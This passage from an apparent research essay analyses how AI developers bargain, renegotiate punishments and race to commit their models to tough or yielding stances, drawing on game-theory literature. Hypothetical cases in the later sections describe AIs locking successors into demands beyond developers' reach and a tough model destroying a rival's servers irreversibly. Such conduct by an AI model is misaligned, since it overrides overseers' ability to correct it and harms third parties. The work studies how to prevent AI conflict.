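In this example, cooperation also collapses at intervals if the relationship has a known end, even though neither side ever defaults. Counting back from the final date, the loans that this threat can support grow with each period, until they are too large for the poorer project. Only one outcome is then left that the two sides would not renegotiate, so the lender has nothing to threaten with. In the period before that, the loan drops back to its smallest size.

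All these results are for two players. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their tests suit larger groups, because some players could renegotiate without the rest. With three developers, two might forgive each other at the third's expense.

### Fines and buying off a punishment

Some games have no equilibrium that passes the strong test. Price competition between patient firms is one example. Schultz (1992), in *A Note on Strongly Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, identifies a broader class of such games, in which one player can gain in the short run by breaking any of the best available agreements.

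If rivals can pay each other, a fine can compensate the punisher for a punishment that would otherwise hurt both sides, so the punisher no longer wants to cancel it. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) studies players who can transfer income to each other and who each receive, in every period, more than three times the largest gain or loss in the game. If the players are patient enough, strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria always exist, and all of them are almost efficient.

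A fine is not enough by itself. In Baliga and Evans's model, players choose their payments and actions at the same time. Suppose B goes back to cooperating after A's breach and waits for A to pay. A can withhold the money, defect again and earn 3, and do the same in every later release, so no fine, however large, makes paying the better choice. In the equilibria that Baliga and Evans construct, the punisher also holds the offender to the lowest payoff it can impose while the offender pays.

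They acknowledge that their strong test may be too strict, because it lets players abandon an agreement for another that may not be credible either. They also note that an offender facing a very lopsided punishment might refuse to go along with it because it seems unfair. They reply that an offender who entered the agreement voluntarily has little ground for complaint. But a model might make that decision, and it might have learned from people to reject unfair splits.

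In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson let the offender pay to cancel a punishment. In their model, the two sides negotiate at the start of every period. If they fail to agree, no money changes hands and they may act in ways that hurt both, as a firm and its workers do in a strike. If they agree, they choose the best outcome available and divide the gain according to their bargaining power. In equilibrium they always agree, but what would have happened without an agreement determines who pays whom.

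In a simplified version with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, if A and B fail to agree after A's breach, A cooperates and B defects for one release, giving them 0 and 3. If they agree, they can both cooperate and share 4 units instead of 3. With equal bargaining power, they split the extra unit, so A transfers 1.5 units to B and they end up with 0.5 and 3.5. Renegotiation therefore weakens the penalty but doesn't remove it. A loses 1.5 units for the breach instead of 2, and deterrence requires a δ of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2.

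Bargaining power can decide whether the penalty works. If A could claim the whole gain from agreeing, it would end up with 1, and its loss of 1 unit in the next release would matter less to it than the unit it gained by cheating. If B could claim the whole gain, A would get 0 and the threshold would return to 1/2. Miller and Watson find more generally that the division of bargaining power can greatly affect how much the players earn in total.

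By the same reasoning, a threat of mutual destruction can fail to punish a developer that cheated. Suppose that, in the game over ten units, failure to agree would lead to one release of fighting, in which neither side gets anything. Two developers with equal bargaining power would agree to split the units equally, so the offender, A, would get the same 5 units as if it had never cheated. The threat punishes A only if disagreement would be worse for A than for B.

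### When refusing an offer pays

Other economists reject the assumption that players will always drop a punishment when both prefer something else. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, Pearce argues that players' expectations, and which statements they find credible, must depend on what has already happened. According to Farrell and Maskin, he accepts that an agreement may contain punishments that are worse for both sides than cooperation. He rejects a punishment only if it is worse for both than the worst continuation of some rival agreement. Players have little reason to object to a harsh punishment if every alternative agreement needs one just as harsh. In the limit of very patient players, this kind of renegotiation does not make them worse off.

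Permanent mutual defection still fails Pearce's test when δ is above 1/2. If the offender instead makes amends for one release, both developers always have average payoffs above 1, even while one of them is being punished. A shorter spell of mutual defection would pass if every other arrangement at some point left one developer at least as badly off.

Farrell and Maskin also describe two theories in which the original agreement keeps its authority after the players renegotiate. In Peter DeMarzo's version, either player can insist on returning to it at any time. Geir Asheim uses a similar idea to show that an offer of forgiveness might be a trap. Suppose A has cheated, and B agrees to cancel a punishment that would have hurt them both. B can then cheat A and insist on the original terms. Under those terms, both sides were at fault for not carrying out the punishment, so B escapes punishment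 for cheating. A might therefore prefer to accept the original punishment.

In Safronov and Strulovici's model, one of the players may get a chance after each period to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or refuses. If the other player accepts, they carry out the plan. The players also share a norm about what to do after a refusal, which can reward the player who refused and punish the one who proposed. The paper compares this to bribery, where someone who exposes a bribe may gain and the person who offered it may suffer.

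Suppose that, as a punishment, A's and B's models each cooperate only 20 per cent of the time from now on, which earns the developers 1.2 each on average. A proposes full cooperation, which would earn them 2 each. If B refuses, then under the norm A's model always cooperates and B's does so 55 per cent of the time, which gives A 1.1 and B 2.45. B therefore does better by refusing, and A would have done better not to propose cooperation. If a proposal by B would have the same result with the roles reversed, neither developer makes one, and they stay at 1.2 each although both would prefer 2.

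Safronov and Strulovici study which arrangements can survive renegotiation when the players are very patient and can often make proposals. Each player must get more than it could secure alone and more than it would get in its rival's favorite outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any arrangement that gives each side more than 1 meets both requirements, so renegotiation doesn't rule out any arrangement that was possible without it.

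In the game over ten units, each side needs more than 3, so the developers could remain in an arrangement worth 3.5 each, in which their models fight about 30 per cent of the time. The weak test rules out any planned fight in that game. Renegotiation guarantees the best outcome only when the players' interests coincide, as when the two developers chose a common way to settle disputes in the earlier example.

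The tests thus disagree about the same Prisoner's Dilemma arrangements, even when the developers are patient:

| Arrangement | Farrell and Maskin, weak | Farrell and Maskin, strong | Pearce | Safronov and Strulovici |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation; an offender makes amends for one release | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Models cooperate 20 per cent of the time throughout; an offender makes amends | Passes | Fails | Fails | Can pass |
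| Full cooperation; after a breach, models cooperate 20 per cent of the time for good | Fails | Fails | Fails | Can pass |

"Renegotiation-proof" therefore refers to several different assumptions about what happens when one side proposes to cancel a punishment. Two developers that can talk in private and have no shared rule about such proposals are closest to the situation Farrell and Maskin describe. B would gain little by refusing A's offer, so a punishment that hurt them both would probably not last.

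Safronov and Strulovici's norm requires more of the developers, because B must expect A to accept worse terms after a refusal, and A must expect B to insist on them. Such expectations are easier to imagine in an industry with settled customs than between two firms facing a new kind of dispute. If such a norm did exist, it could preserve a deterrent, but it could also prolong a damaging conflict between two developers. In a later version of their theory, *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms* (2017), Safronov and Strulovici find that wasteful norms can arise even when the players see every action and can credibly commit to rules.

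## Bargaining when commitments can be withdrawn at a cost

If two developers whose models are in conflict can't agree to back down together, each can still back down alone, but it usually loses something by doing so. It has to pay for the change, it may lose customers who wanted a tough negotiator, and later rivals may take its threats less seriously. Economists have modelled these losses in several ways. They mostly agree that a bargainer who would lose more by backing down gets a better deal, but they disagree about how often the two sides end up in conflict.

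### Backing down from a fight over ten units

Suppose A and B have both released tough models in the game over ten units, so neither is getting anything. Each now decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to make its model yield. Making it yield costs *k* units.

| A's payoff, B's payoff | B withdraws | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A withdraws** | 5 − *k*, 5 − *k* | 3 − *k*, 7 |
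| **A holds out** | 7, 3 − *k* | 0, 0 |

If *k* is more than 3, backing down against a tough rival is worse than fighting on, so neither developer backs down. If *k* is less than 3, each developer would rather back down than fight on, but would most like the other to back down, so the game is Chicken again. In two of the equilibria, one developer backs down and the other fights on, but the payoffs don't determine which one backs down.

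There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each developer withdraws with the same probability *q*. A developer will randomize only if both options earn it the same on average. Withdrawing earns 5 − *k* if the rival also withdraws and 3 − *k* if it doesn't, an average of 3 − *k* + 2*q*. Holding out earns 7 if the rival withdraws and nothing otherwise, an average of 7*q*. The two are equal when *q* = (3 − *k*)/5.

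The fight continues if neither developer withdraws, which has probability (1 − *q*)². That is 0.36 when *k* is 1 and 0.16 when withdrawing is free. In this equilibrium, conflict is rarer when commitments are easier to revise, but it still occurs because each developer hopes that the other will give way.

Easy revision also affects which models the developers train. A developer in a fight between two tough models can expect 7*q* units. When withdrawing carries no penalty, that comes to 4.2, which is more than the 3 units it would get from a yielding model. Training a tough model is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers train one. Once *k* exceeds about 0.86, a fight is worth less than 3 units, and in the symmetric equilibrium each developer trains a tough model only some of the time.

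| Withdrawal cost | Chance that a developer trains a tough model | Chance that two tough models keep fighting | Overall chance of a lasting fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 91% | 36% | 30% |
| 2 | 56% | 64% | 20% |
| 3 or more | 40% | 100% | 16% |

The chance of a lasting fight is highest, at about 33 per cent, when withdrawing costs 0.86 units. That cost is low enough to tempt both developers into being tough, but high enough to stop them backing down most of the time. These figures leave out any damage the models do before a developer withdraws. Including it would count against low withdrawal costs, because they lead both developers to start out tough.

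When the two developers' costs differ, the same method can make a higher cost of withdrawing look like a disadvantage. Suppose both models are tough, and withdrawing costs A 2 units and B nothing. B withdraws only 20 per cent of the time, the rate that leaves A indifferent between withdrawing and holding firm, while A withdraws 60 per cent of the time. A averages 1.4 units and B 4.2. But if A's cost rises above 3, A never withdraws, so B does and A gets 7. The equilibrium in which both sometimes withdraw is therefore a poor guide to who gets the larger share.

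### Who gets the larger share

Schelling thought that bargainers gain from being unable to retreat. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) proves a version of this for commitments that are only partly binding. Two bargainers simultaneously commit to shares of a cake. Each can later accept less, at a cost that rises with the shortfall, and each knows the other's costs. If their demands add up to more than the cake, they settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, net of the costs of backing down. In the model's only equilibrium, a bargainer's share rises with its marginal cost of revoking, meaning the extra cost of conceding a little more.

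Suppose the cost of backing down is proportional to the amount conceded, so that A loses a further *a* units for each unit it concedes and B loses a further *b*. They then divide the cake in the ratio 1 + *a* to 1 + *b*. With ten units, *a* at 3 and *b* at 1, A gets 6.7 and B gets 3.3. They demand exactly these amounts from the start, so neither has to back down. An earlier paper, Muthoo (1992), *Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining*, uses revocable commitments to link two standard models: John Nash's, in which incompatible demands leave both sides with nothing, and Ariel Rubinstein's, in which the two sides take turns making offers.

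In Muthoo's 1996 model, bargainers can't end up in lasting conflict, because a compromise is imposed whenever their demands are incompatible. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, drops this guaranteed compromise. After incompatible demands, each side chooses whether to stick to its own demand or accept the other's offer, and if both stick, both get nothing.

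Demanding too much can backfire under these rules, because a side left with too little to cover the cost of conceding can credibly refuse to concede. Suppose conceding costs each side 1 unit per unit conceded, and A demands 9 of the 10 units, leaving 1 for B. If B plans to demand 3, the demands exceed the total by 2, so either side would lose 2 by accepting the other's offer. Accepting would leave B with 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than nothing, so B will never accept. A would get 7 − 2 = 5 by accepting, which is better than nothing, so A gives in.

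By this reasoning, only moderate divisions are possible. Dutta proves that B's share divided by A's must lie between *b*/(1 + *a*) and (1 + *b*)/*a*. If both costs are 1, each side gets between 3.3 and 6.7 of the ten units. If A's cost is 3 and B's is 1, A gets between 6 and 8. If both costs are 9, each side gets between 4.7 and 5.3, so high costs determine the division almost completely. The demands always add up to exactly ten, and neither side fights.

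The developers in the invented game fight partly because they can choose only between two dispositions. By analogy with Dutta's result, a developer that trained its model to hold out for 5.5 units instead of 7 might get that amount without a fight, because its rival would still have something to lose.

Even a commitment that almost always fails can shift the division. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues. Two months later he accepted pension cuts and a freer labour market in return for an €86 billion rescue package. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why negotiators announce red lines that most observers expect them to cross.

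In Tatur's basic model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and try to commit to it. Each attempt succeeds with only a small probability, and the other side can't see whether it has succeeded. A side that isn't committed can insist on its price or compromise, and if both compromise, they settle on a price in between. An uncommitted side that insists will lose the whole deal if its opponent turns out to be committed, so it will compromise when the other side's proposal is only slightly greedy. Each side therefore makes its proposal greedier until the other is indifferent between insisting and compromising.

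As an invented example, suppose A's commitment holds 3 per cent of the time and B's 1 per cent, and they split the difference when both compromise. A then demands about 7.6 of the ten units and B about 2.6. They nearly always settle on 7.5 for A and 2.5 for B. They fail to agree only when both commitments hold, which happens 3 times in 10,000. A's advantage comes from being three times as likely as B to be committed, and it would be much the same if both chances were a tenth as large.

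Tatur then lets the cost of breaking a commitment vary. In equilibria where both sides try to commit, the outcome depends on how often a side faces any cost. The size of the cost makes no difference in the limit, provided it is sometimes prohibitive. A developer could therefore gain a little from a small chance that its overnight change of instructions won't work, as long as its rival doesn't face a larger chance of this.

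### When a commitment may or may not hold

The bargainers in Tatur's model rarely fight, because their commitments rarely hold. More dependable commitments can be dangerous when nobody knows in advance whether they will hold. The economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this in 1982. As Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford's bargainers choose their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands clash, each bargainer privately learns how much it would lose and decides whether to stick to its demand.

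Similarly, a developer that releases a tough model may not know whether new instructions would overcome the training, or how many customers would object.

Dutta analyses a version in which backing down costs either nothing or more than everything at stake. Suppose the cost is prohibitive 20 per cent of the time, and A and B each plan to ask for 5 of the ten units. If A asks for 6.5 instead, the payoffs are as follows.

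| Who can back down | Chance | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 5.75 | 4.25 |
| Only B | 16% | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Only A | 16% | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 4% | 0 | 0 |

B backs down whenever it can, because doing so earns it 4.1 units on average, while sticking to its demand would earn it 4 (an 80 per cent chance of 5). A's average rises from 5 to about 5.5, even though it now risks getting nothing. B has the same reason to ask for more, so the plan to ask for 5 each is not an equilibrium. Dutta proves that every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict if the chance of a prohibitive cost is below one half. Above one half, conflict is still possible, but some equilibria avoid it.

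*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models negotiators who can attempt a binding commitment at a small cost. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain once the negotiators rule out strategies that are always worse than some alternative. In two of them one side gets everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts sometimes fail, both sides demand everything, according to Dutta.

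Both negotiators demand everything because chance alone decides whether a commitment holds, and a negotiator whose attempt fails has to back down. Asking for less doesn't make the other side any more likely to give in. Suppose commitments hold 90 per cent of the time, and the two sides split the ten units equally if both attempts fail. Ignoring the small cost of trying, a negotiator whose opponent demands all ten units averages 0.95 units by doing the same and 0.5 by making no commitment. When both demand everything, they fight 81 per cent of the time. If commitments held only 20 per cent of the time, they would fight 4 per cent of the time and average 4.8 units each.

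According to Miettinen's *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), the key finding of recent work on the subject is that costly commitments that may fail can make waste unavoidable. But this result depends on demands not affecting whether commitments hold. Dutta's 2011 paper also considers bargainers who both learn the costs of backing down, with slight errors, after making their demands. A government and a protest movement might learn them from opinion polls. If the costs can take any value in a range, conflict disappears when both sides face the same cost, or when their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. A larger demand leaves the other side with less if it backs down, so it is more likely to stick to its own demand. This gives bargainers a reason to moderate their demands again.

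### New demands after a failed round

In the models discussed so far, two sides that both stick to their demands lose their only chance of a deal. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets them try again. In each round, both sides make demands and then choose whether to stick or concede. Conceding has a known cost that rises with the amount conceded. If both stick, they start another round, which either side can open with a lower demand at no cost.

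A series of releases has a similar structure, since a developer can soften its next release at little extra cost. Dutta's justification comes from politics, where voters may notice an explicit surrender but overlook a milder position in later talks.

The two sides in this model may agree at once, or they may first waste some rounds on demands that neither expects the other to accept. The longest possible deadlock depends on the cost of conceding, and Dutta's formula gives this limit for strategies that depend only on the date and the current demands. If δ is 0.99 per round and conceding costs each side 1 unit for every unit conceded, the deadlock can last up to 40 rounds, by which time a third of the value has gone. If conceding costs 0.1 units per unit conceded, the limit is 4 rounds. The deadlock is limited because a side that faces a long wait would rather concede to a moderate demand,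 so the other side can gain by making one. This is easier when conceding costs less.

Dutta then applies a version of Farrell and Maskin's weak test. Every round starts the same game afresh, so if the two sides expect to agree after ten wasted rounds, both would gain by agreeing on those terms now. The test therefore rules out every equilibrium in which agreement is delayed. Endless deadlock would pass the test, as permanent defection did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but either side could break it with a demand that the other would rather accept, so it is not an equilibrium here and only immediate agreement remains.

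If the two sides are equally patient, the range of possible shares is the same as in Dutta's one-round game. Otherwise the more patient side does better. As concessions become extremely costly, the range shrinks to a single division. A then gets two thirds if A and B have equal costs but discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, or if they are equally patient but conceding costs A twice as much as it costs B.

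Dutta thinks that the test suits negotiators who know each other well enough to avoid outcomes that are worse for both, and that strangers may well delay. Developers whose models have never been in a dispute with each other are closer to strangers.

Ellingsen and Miettinen also extended their model to talks with no fixed end. Negotiators start with incompatible commitments that lapse at random, and they reach agreement once one commitment lapses. If each commitment has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing in any round, this takes about five rounds on average, compared with fewer than one and a half at 50 per cent. The terms are also more equal when commitments lapse faster, and a negotiator whose commitment tends to last longer can expect more.

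Frequent retraining could therefore shorten fights between tough AI models and make the developers' shares more equal. But a developer can choose when to back down, unlike the negotiators in Dutta's bargaining model. Dutta also points out that a commitment in that model is equally likely to hold whether the other side has offered a generous share or nothing.

### Contracts with a price for leaving

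What a party loses by backing down from a threat usually benefits nobody. Two parties to a contract can instead agree that whoever leaves will compensate the other. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes such contracts for software agents that negotiate for different owners. Either agent can cancel at any time by paying a penalty set in the contract. It doesn't have to prove that circumstances have changed, so the contract needn't list every event that might justify leaving.

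Being able to withdraw from a commitment can make a deal possible. Suppose a shipper would otherwise pay $120 to have some goods moved. A carrier's truck would otherwise earn $20, but there is a one in five chance that a job worth $600 will turn up. Without a contract, the carrier can expect 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $600 = $136, so it won't bind itself for less than that, and the shipper won't pay that much.

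Both gain if they instead agree on a price of $80 and let the carrier leave for a penalty of $100. The carrier leaves only if the better job appears, and its average earnings rise to $164. The shipper pays $80 four times out of five. Otherwise it pays the usual $120 but receives the $100 penalty, so its average cost falls from $120 to $68.

When both sides might want to leave a contract, each has a reason to wait. If the other cancels first, the one that waited gets out for free and collects the penalty. Both may therefore stay in a contract that each would pay to leave. Sandholm and Lesser show that contracts that allow cancellation for a penalty can still give both sides more on average than fully binding ones.

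Developers are just as reluctant to withdraw from the fight over ten units if the one that withdraws has to pay *k* to its rival, and the payments cancel out when both withdraw. Each side then saves *k* if both withdraw, but it also gains *k* if it waits and only its rival withdraws, so the two effects offset each other exactly. Each still withdraws with probability (3 − *k*)/5, so at *k* = 1 the fight continues 36 per cent of the time, as before. The only improvement is that the payment is no longer lost, which raises each side's average from 2.8 units to 3.2.

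A penalty for withdrawing is more useful in a promise than in a threat. For example, two developers might agree to keep their models cooperative until the next release, with a penalty for changing them sooner. A developer that discovered a safety problem could then pay the penalty and retrain at once.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | What decides whether a side backs down | Effect on the division | Conflict or delay |
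|---|---|---|---|
| Muthoo (1996) | The model imposes a compromise | Higher cost brings a larger share | None |
| Dutta, one round | Its own choice, with known costs | Higher cost brings a larger share | None |
| Tatur | Its own choice, unless a rare commitment holds | More frequent commitment brings a larger share | Very rare |
| Crawford | Its own choice, with privately known costs | Depends partly on a compromise fixed in advance | Unavoidable in some cases |
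| Ellingsen and Miettinen | Chance | Longer-lasting commitment brings a larger share in the extended model | Frequent if commitments are dependable |
| Dutta, many rounds | Its own choice, with known costs | Higher cost and more patience bring a larger share | None if renegotiation-proof, otherwise possible |

Most of the disagreement about conflict comes from different assumptions about what the two sides know when they make their demands. If each side can work out when the other would back down, it can demand as much as possible without causing a fight. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) make the same distinction in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, writing that when costs are known and backing down is a deliberate choice, commitments typically affect only who gets what. In Crawford's model, bargainers don't know their own costs in advance, so each gambles on being the one who can't back down.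 Bargainers in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model also gamble, and they have no reason to keep their demands modest.

Crawford's model is less informative about the division because it fixes in advance what the two sides get if both back down. Tatur objects that, as commitments weaken, the bargainers end up with that assumed compromise.

Developers' costs don't match any one of these bargaining models. Retraining costs much the same whether the new model concedes a little or a lot, like *k* in the game over ten units. Customers' anger probably grows with the size of the concession, as in Muthoo's and Dutta's models. Rivals will seldom know how large either cost is. A developer could reduce the risk of a fight by making its costs easier to estimate, for instance by publishing contracts that promise customers a refund if it softens the model. But if the refund is too small to matter, rivals will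 see that the threat is weak.

Experiments with people have produced less conflict than some models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide €12 in an ultimatum game, where a rejection left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. In one version, responders could first commit irrevocably to a minimum. In theory they should have demanded €10, but most demanded about half. When both sides could commit at the same time, they again chose about half. By the later rounds, pairs wasted almost no money in either version, whereas rejections remained common when nobody could commit.

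Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose a minimum and the cost of backing down from it. Responders often set the cost too low to bind themselves, although proposers conceded more to those who set it high enough.

A preference for equal splits and equal opportunities may explain much of this restraint. Language models showed similar restraint when they bargained with one another in the study of 38 games. A developer that trains its model to hold out for 7 of 10 units would be removing that restraint.

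## The race to commit first and renegotiation agreed in advance

If a developer gets a larger share by holding out, it has a reason to commit before its rival does. Writers on AI conflict fear that this incentive could push AI systems to make commitments that nobody has thought through. Some suggest that the parties agree in advance how to renegotiate, so that conflicting commitments do less damage.

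### Why agents might rush

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how those consequences came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, because by then giving in is the better option, unless it worries enough about its reputation.

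When two agents that make commitments meet, the one that committed first gets its way. An agent counts as second if it learns of its rival's commitment before making its own, regardless of when the two commitments were made, because it will then adapt to what it has learned. Thinking for longer is therefore risky, since the agent may discover a commitment it would have been better off not knowing about.

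If both agents rush to commit, their commitments can lead to disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Years later they meet, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

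Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might not avoid this problem even if they saw it coming. They would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better individually by committing early, when it knows less. Harmful threats are fairly rare among people, but they might be more common among AIs, because an AI could acquire a lifelong commitment through a change to its code and might be harder to retaliate against than a person. Kokotajlo holds these claims only weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

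### What retraining changes

A developer that can change the code once can usually change it again, so committing early gains the developer less, and a clash between commitments need not last. But this has less effect on the incentive to commit first than one might expect.

In the game over ten units, A does better by training a tough model if it thinks B is less than 40 per cent likely to have one. Retraining does not change this threshold, because it reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion.

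How long a commitment lasts does matter if A loses something by rushing. If A thinks B is 20 per cent likely to have committed, a tough model earns A 1 unit more per release on average than a yielding one. When δ is 0.99, that adds up to 100 units for a permanent commitment, but only 1 unit for a commitment that lasts one release. If A had to skip safety tests worth 10 units to be first, it would do so only for the permanent commitment.

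Retraining can also end a fight between two tough models, though the prospect of cheap withdrawal makes developers readier to train them.

A race could remain dangerous despite retraining in at least three ways. First, an agent may do something irreversible before anyone retrains it. If a tough model wipes a rival's servers within an hour, no later release will restore them. The threat also remains effective, because a rival that expects to lose its servers within the hour gains nothing from the prospect of a softer model next week.

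An agent might also bind a successor. In an example from the 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Retraining the original AIs would not remove the successors' demands if the developers had no access to the successors. Developers do not intend to give present models this much freedom, and Anthropic's constraint against models undermining its oversight seems to forbid binding a successor in this way.

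Finally, an agent may avoid learning about its rival's commitment, so that the commitment cannot influence it.

### Choosing without looking

This last possibility is central to Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026). In its model, two agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource. Each eventually commits to a program, a procedure that uses information about the other's program to determine what to demand and what to do if talks fail. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept. Otherwise, it would accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

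In the model, T is the time when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs report their demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If not, each agent does what its program prescribes for that case.

Before T, an agent can do three kinds of things:

- It can commit to limits on its program without choosing the whole program. For example, it might hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, or put norms of impartial bargaining into a document that outsiders can audit.
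- It can open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking or by developing new ways to commit.

Closing a channel can be worthwhile if Alice wants to commit to a sophisticated program but can't yet do so credibly. In the meantime, Bob might lock in a high demand, but he has a reason to do so only if he expects it to influence her. Closing the channel shows him that it won't, though there is a danger that he may do the same.

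Bob can look at Alice's program and choose a compatible one to avoid a fight. But if Alice can tell that he looked, she may infer that he intends to adapt, and so write her program to demand more from anyone who looks. Bob may then prefer to choose without looking and accept some risk of a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a promise to back down if the demands clash has the same weakness, because the other side can exploit it by demanding more. For example, in the game over ten units, if A's model is tough except against tough models, B can get 7 by training a tough one.

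The power to retrain amounts to such a promise, since rivals know that a developer can adapt after seeing their releases. To choose blind, the developer would have to ignore public news about its competitors or give up the ability to respond to it. Neither seems likely for a company that follows its rivals' releases closely.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It considers only two agents at a time, which leaves out most of the effects of reputation. It also omits developers' strategic choices, such as whether to train their models to cooperate. However, it does not assume that the agents commit simultaneously or reach a Nash equilibrium.

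DiGiovanni expects real commitments to be less than fully credible, but doubts that this would make a qualitative difference to the most promising ways of preventing conflict. This defence applies more to the remedies than to the race to commit first. If developers can retrain their models after T, each side's knowledge of the other's program is reliable only for the length of the revision lag, and the two phases start over with each release. The model therefore fits a single dispute between two deployed agents better than a long rivalry between their developers.

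### Agreeing while the stakes are unclear

The developers whom DiGiovanni leaves out may be the best people to prevent a clash. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that they are better placed to do so than the more capable AI systems that will follow them. Those systems would face "incompatibility problems all the way down", because they would disagree about which principle for dividing things is fair, and any procedure for settling that disagreement would also favour one side.

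Present developers know much less about who would gain from a given arrangement, but they can be fairly sure that a catastrophic conflict would be bad for them. Their ignorance makes the problem resemble one where both sides want the same thing and only have to agree on how to get it. Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding losses than about securing the largest possible gains, which should also make them easier to satisfy.

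Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the related point that some deals about the period after AI surpasses people benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so the two sides have to make them early.

Developers can reach an agreement more easily when they don't know who will gain from it, but this ignorance does not help them keep it. They learn more about who is gaining with each release, and the one that is losing can retrain its model. Torges partly answers this problem by arguing that agreements to coordinate are largely self-enforcing, because a party that deviates also hurts itself. In the battle of the sexes, for example, neither side gains by abandoning a choice that both have made.

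Torges uses this game to compare ways AI development might unfold. If one developer moves first and the other sees its choice, the second follows. If they choose simultaneously, as in a close race, they may or may not coordinate. Successive releases are like playing the game repeatedly, and Torges considers that outcome uncertain too, because each side may accept a failure to coordinate now in the hope that the other will give way later.

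A developer can have reason to hold out for its favourite procedure even when the other is unlikely to give way. Suppose two developers must choose a common procedure for settling disputes. A gets 6 units per release under its favourite procedure and 4 under B's, and B's payoffs are the reverse. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. By holding out for one release instead of accepting B's procedure, A gives up 4 units. If B then switches for good, A gains 2 units in every later release, worth 198 in total when δ is 0.99. A therefore expects to gain by holding out if it thinks B is more than about 2 per cent likely to switch. B can make the same calculation, so two patient developers could remain incompatible for many releases.

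Retraining may still help developers who have never thought about the problem. Torges describes two laboratories whose early systems interact badly. The laboratories adjust later releases until the systems interact well. This works only if both laboratories can survive the early failures and development is gradual enough for what they learn to apply to more powerful systems.

Developers could also avoid the problem by building a single system together. Torges thinks this would be safer and much harder to go back on than an agreement to build compatible systems. But he suspects that developers would often prefer compatible systems, because merging two organisations is expensive.

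### Programs that renegotiate

Rivals who can't agree on what is fair might still agree to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as its original strategy would have, whatever that strategy was. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two sides that would otherwise go to war over a territory, but instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

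Suppose the territory is worth 10 units, A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 4 units by fighting. On average, war is then worth 2 units to A and nothing to B, while the lottery is worth 6 to A and 4 to B.

DiGiovanni and colleagues study such arrangements in program games, where each player submits a computer program that can read the other's before acting. Players can then cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. If both submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither can gain by submitting a different one.

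Two parties that can read each other's programs can still clash. In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals, who prefer different slots but would both accept a third. Each principal might think the other's program will probably give way to one that insists on its preferred slot, so both submit programs that insist, and they never meet. Both principals reasoned correctly, but from wrong beliefs about each other.

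A renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever program its owner would otherwise have used, which serves as the default. It works as follows:

1. It reads the rival's program. If that is not a renegotiation program, it follows its default.
2. Otherwise, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
3. It looks up which outcome, at least as good for both sides, it would accept instead. If the rival's program names the same outcome, both carry it out.
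4. If the two programs name different outcomes, both follow their defaults.

Suppose A's default demands 7 units of the territory, B's default demands 5, and both go to war if refused. If both programs name the lottery, A and B hold it instead of fighting, and their initial demands stay the same.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that when both sides add the same second stage, neither ends up worse off, whatever the defaults. They also show that each side has no reason to leave it out if it is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Not punishing means that, when no renegotiation takes place, the rival's program responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default inside it.

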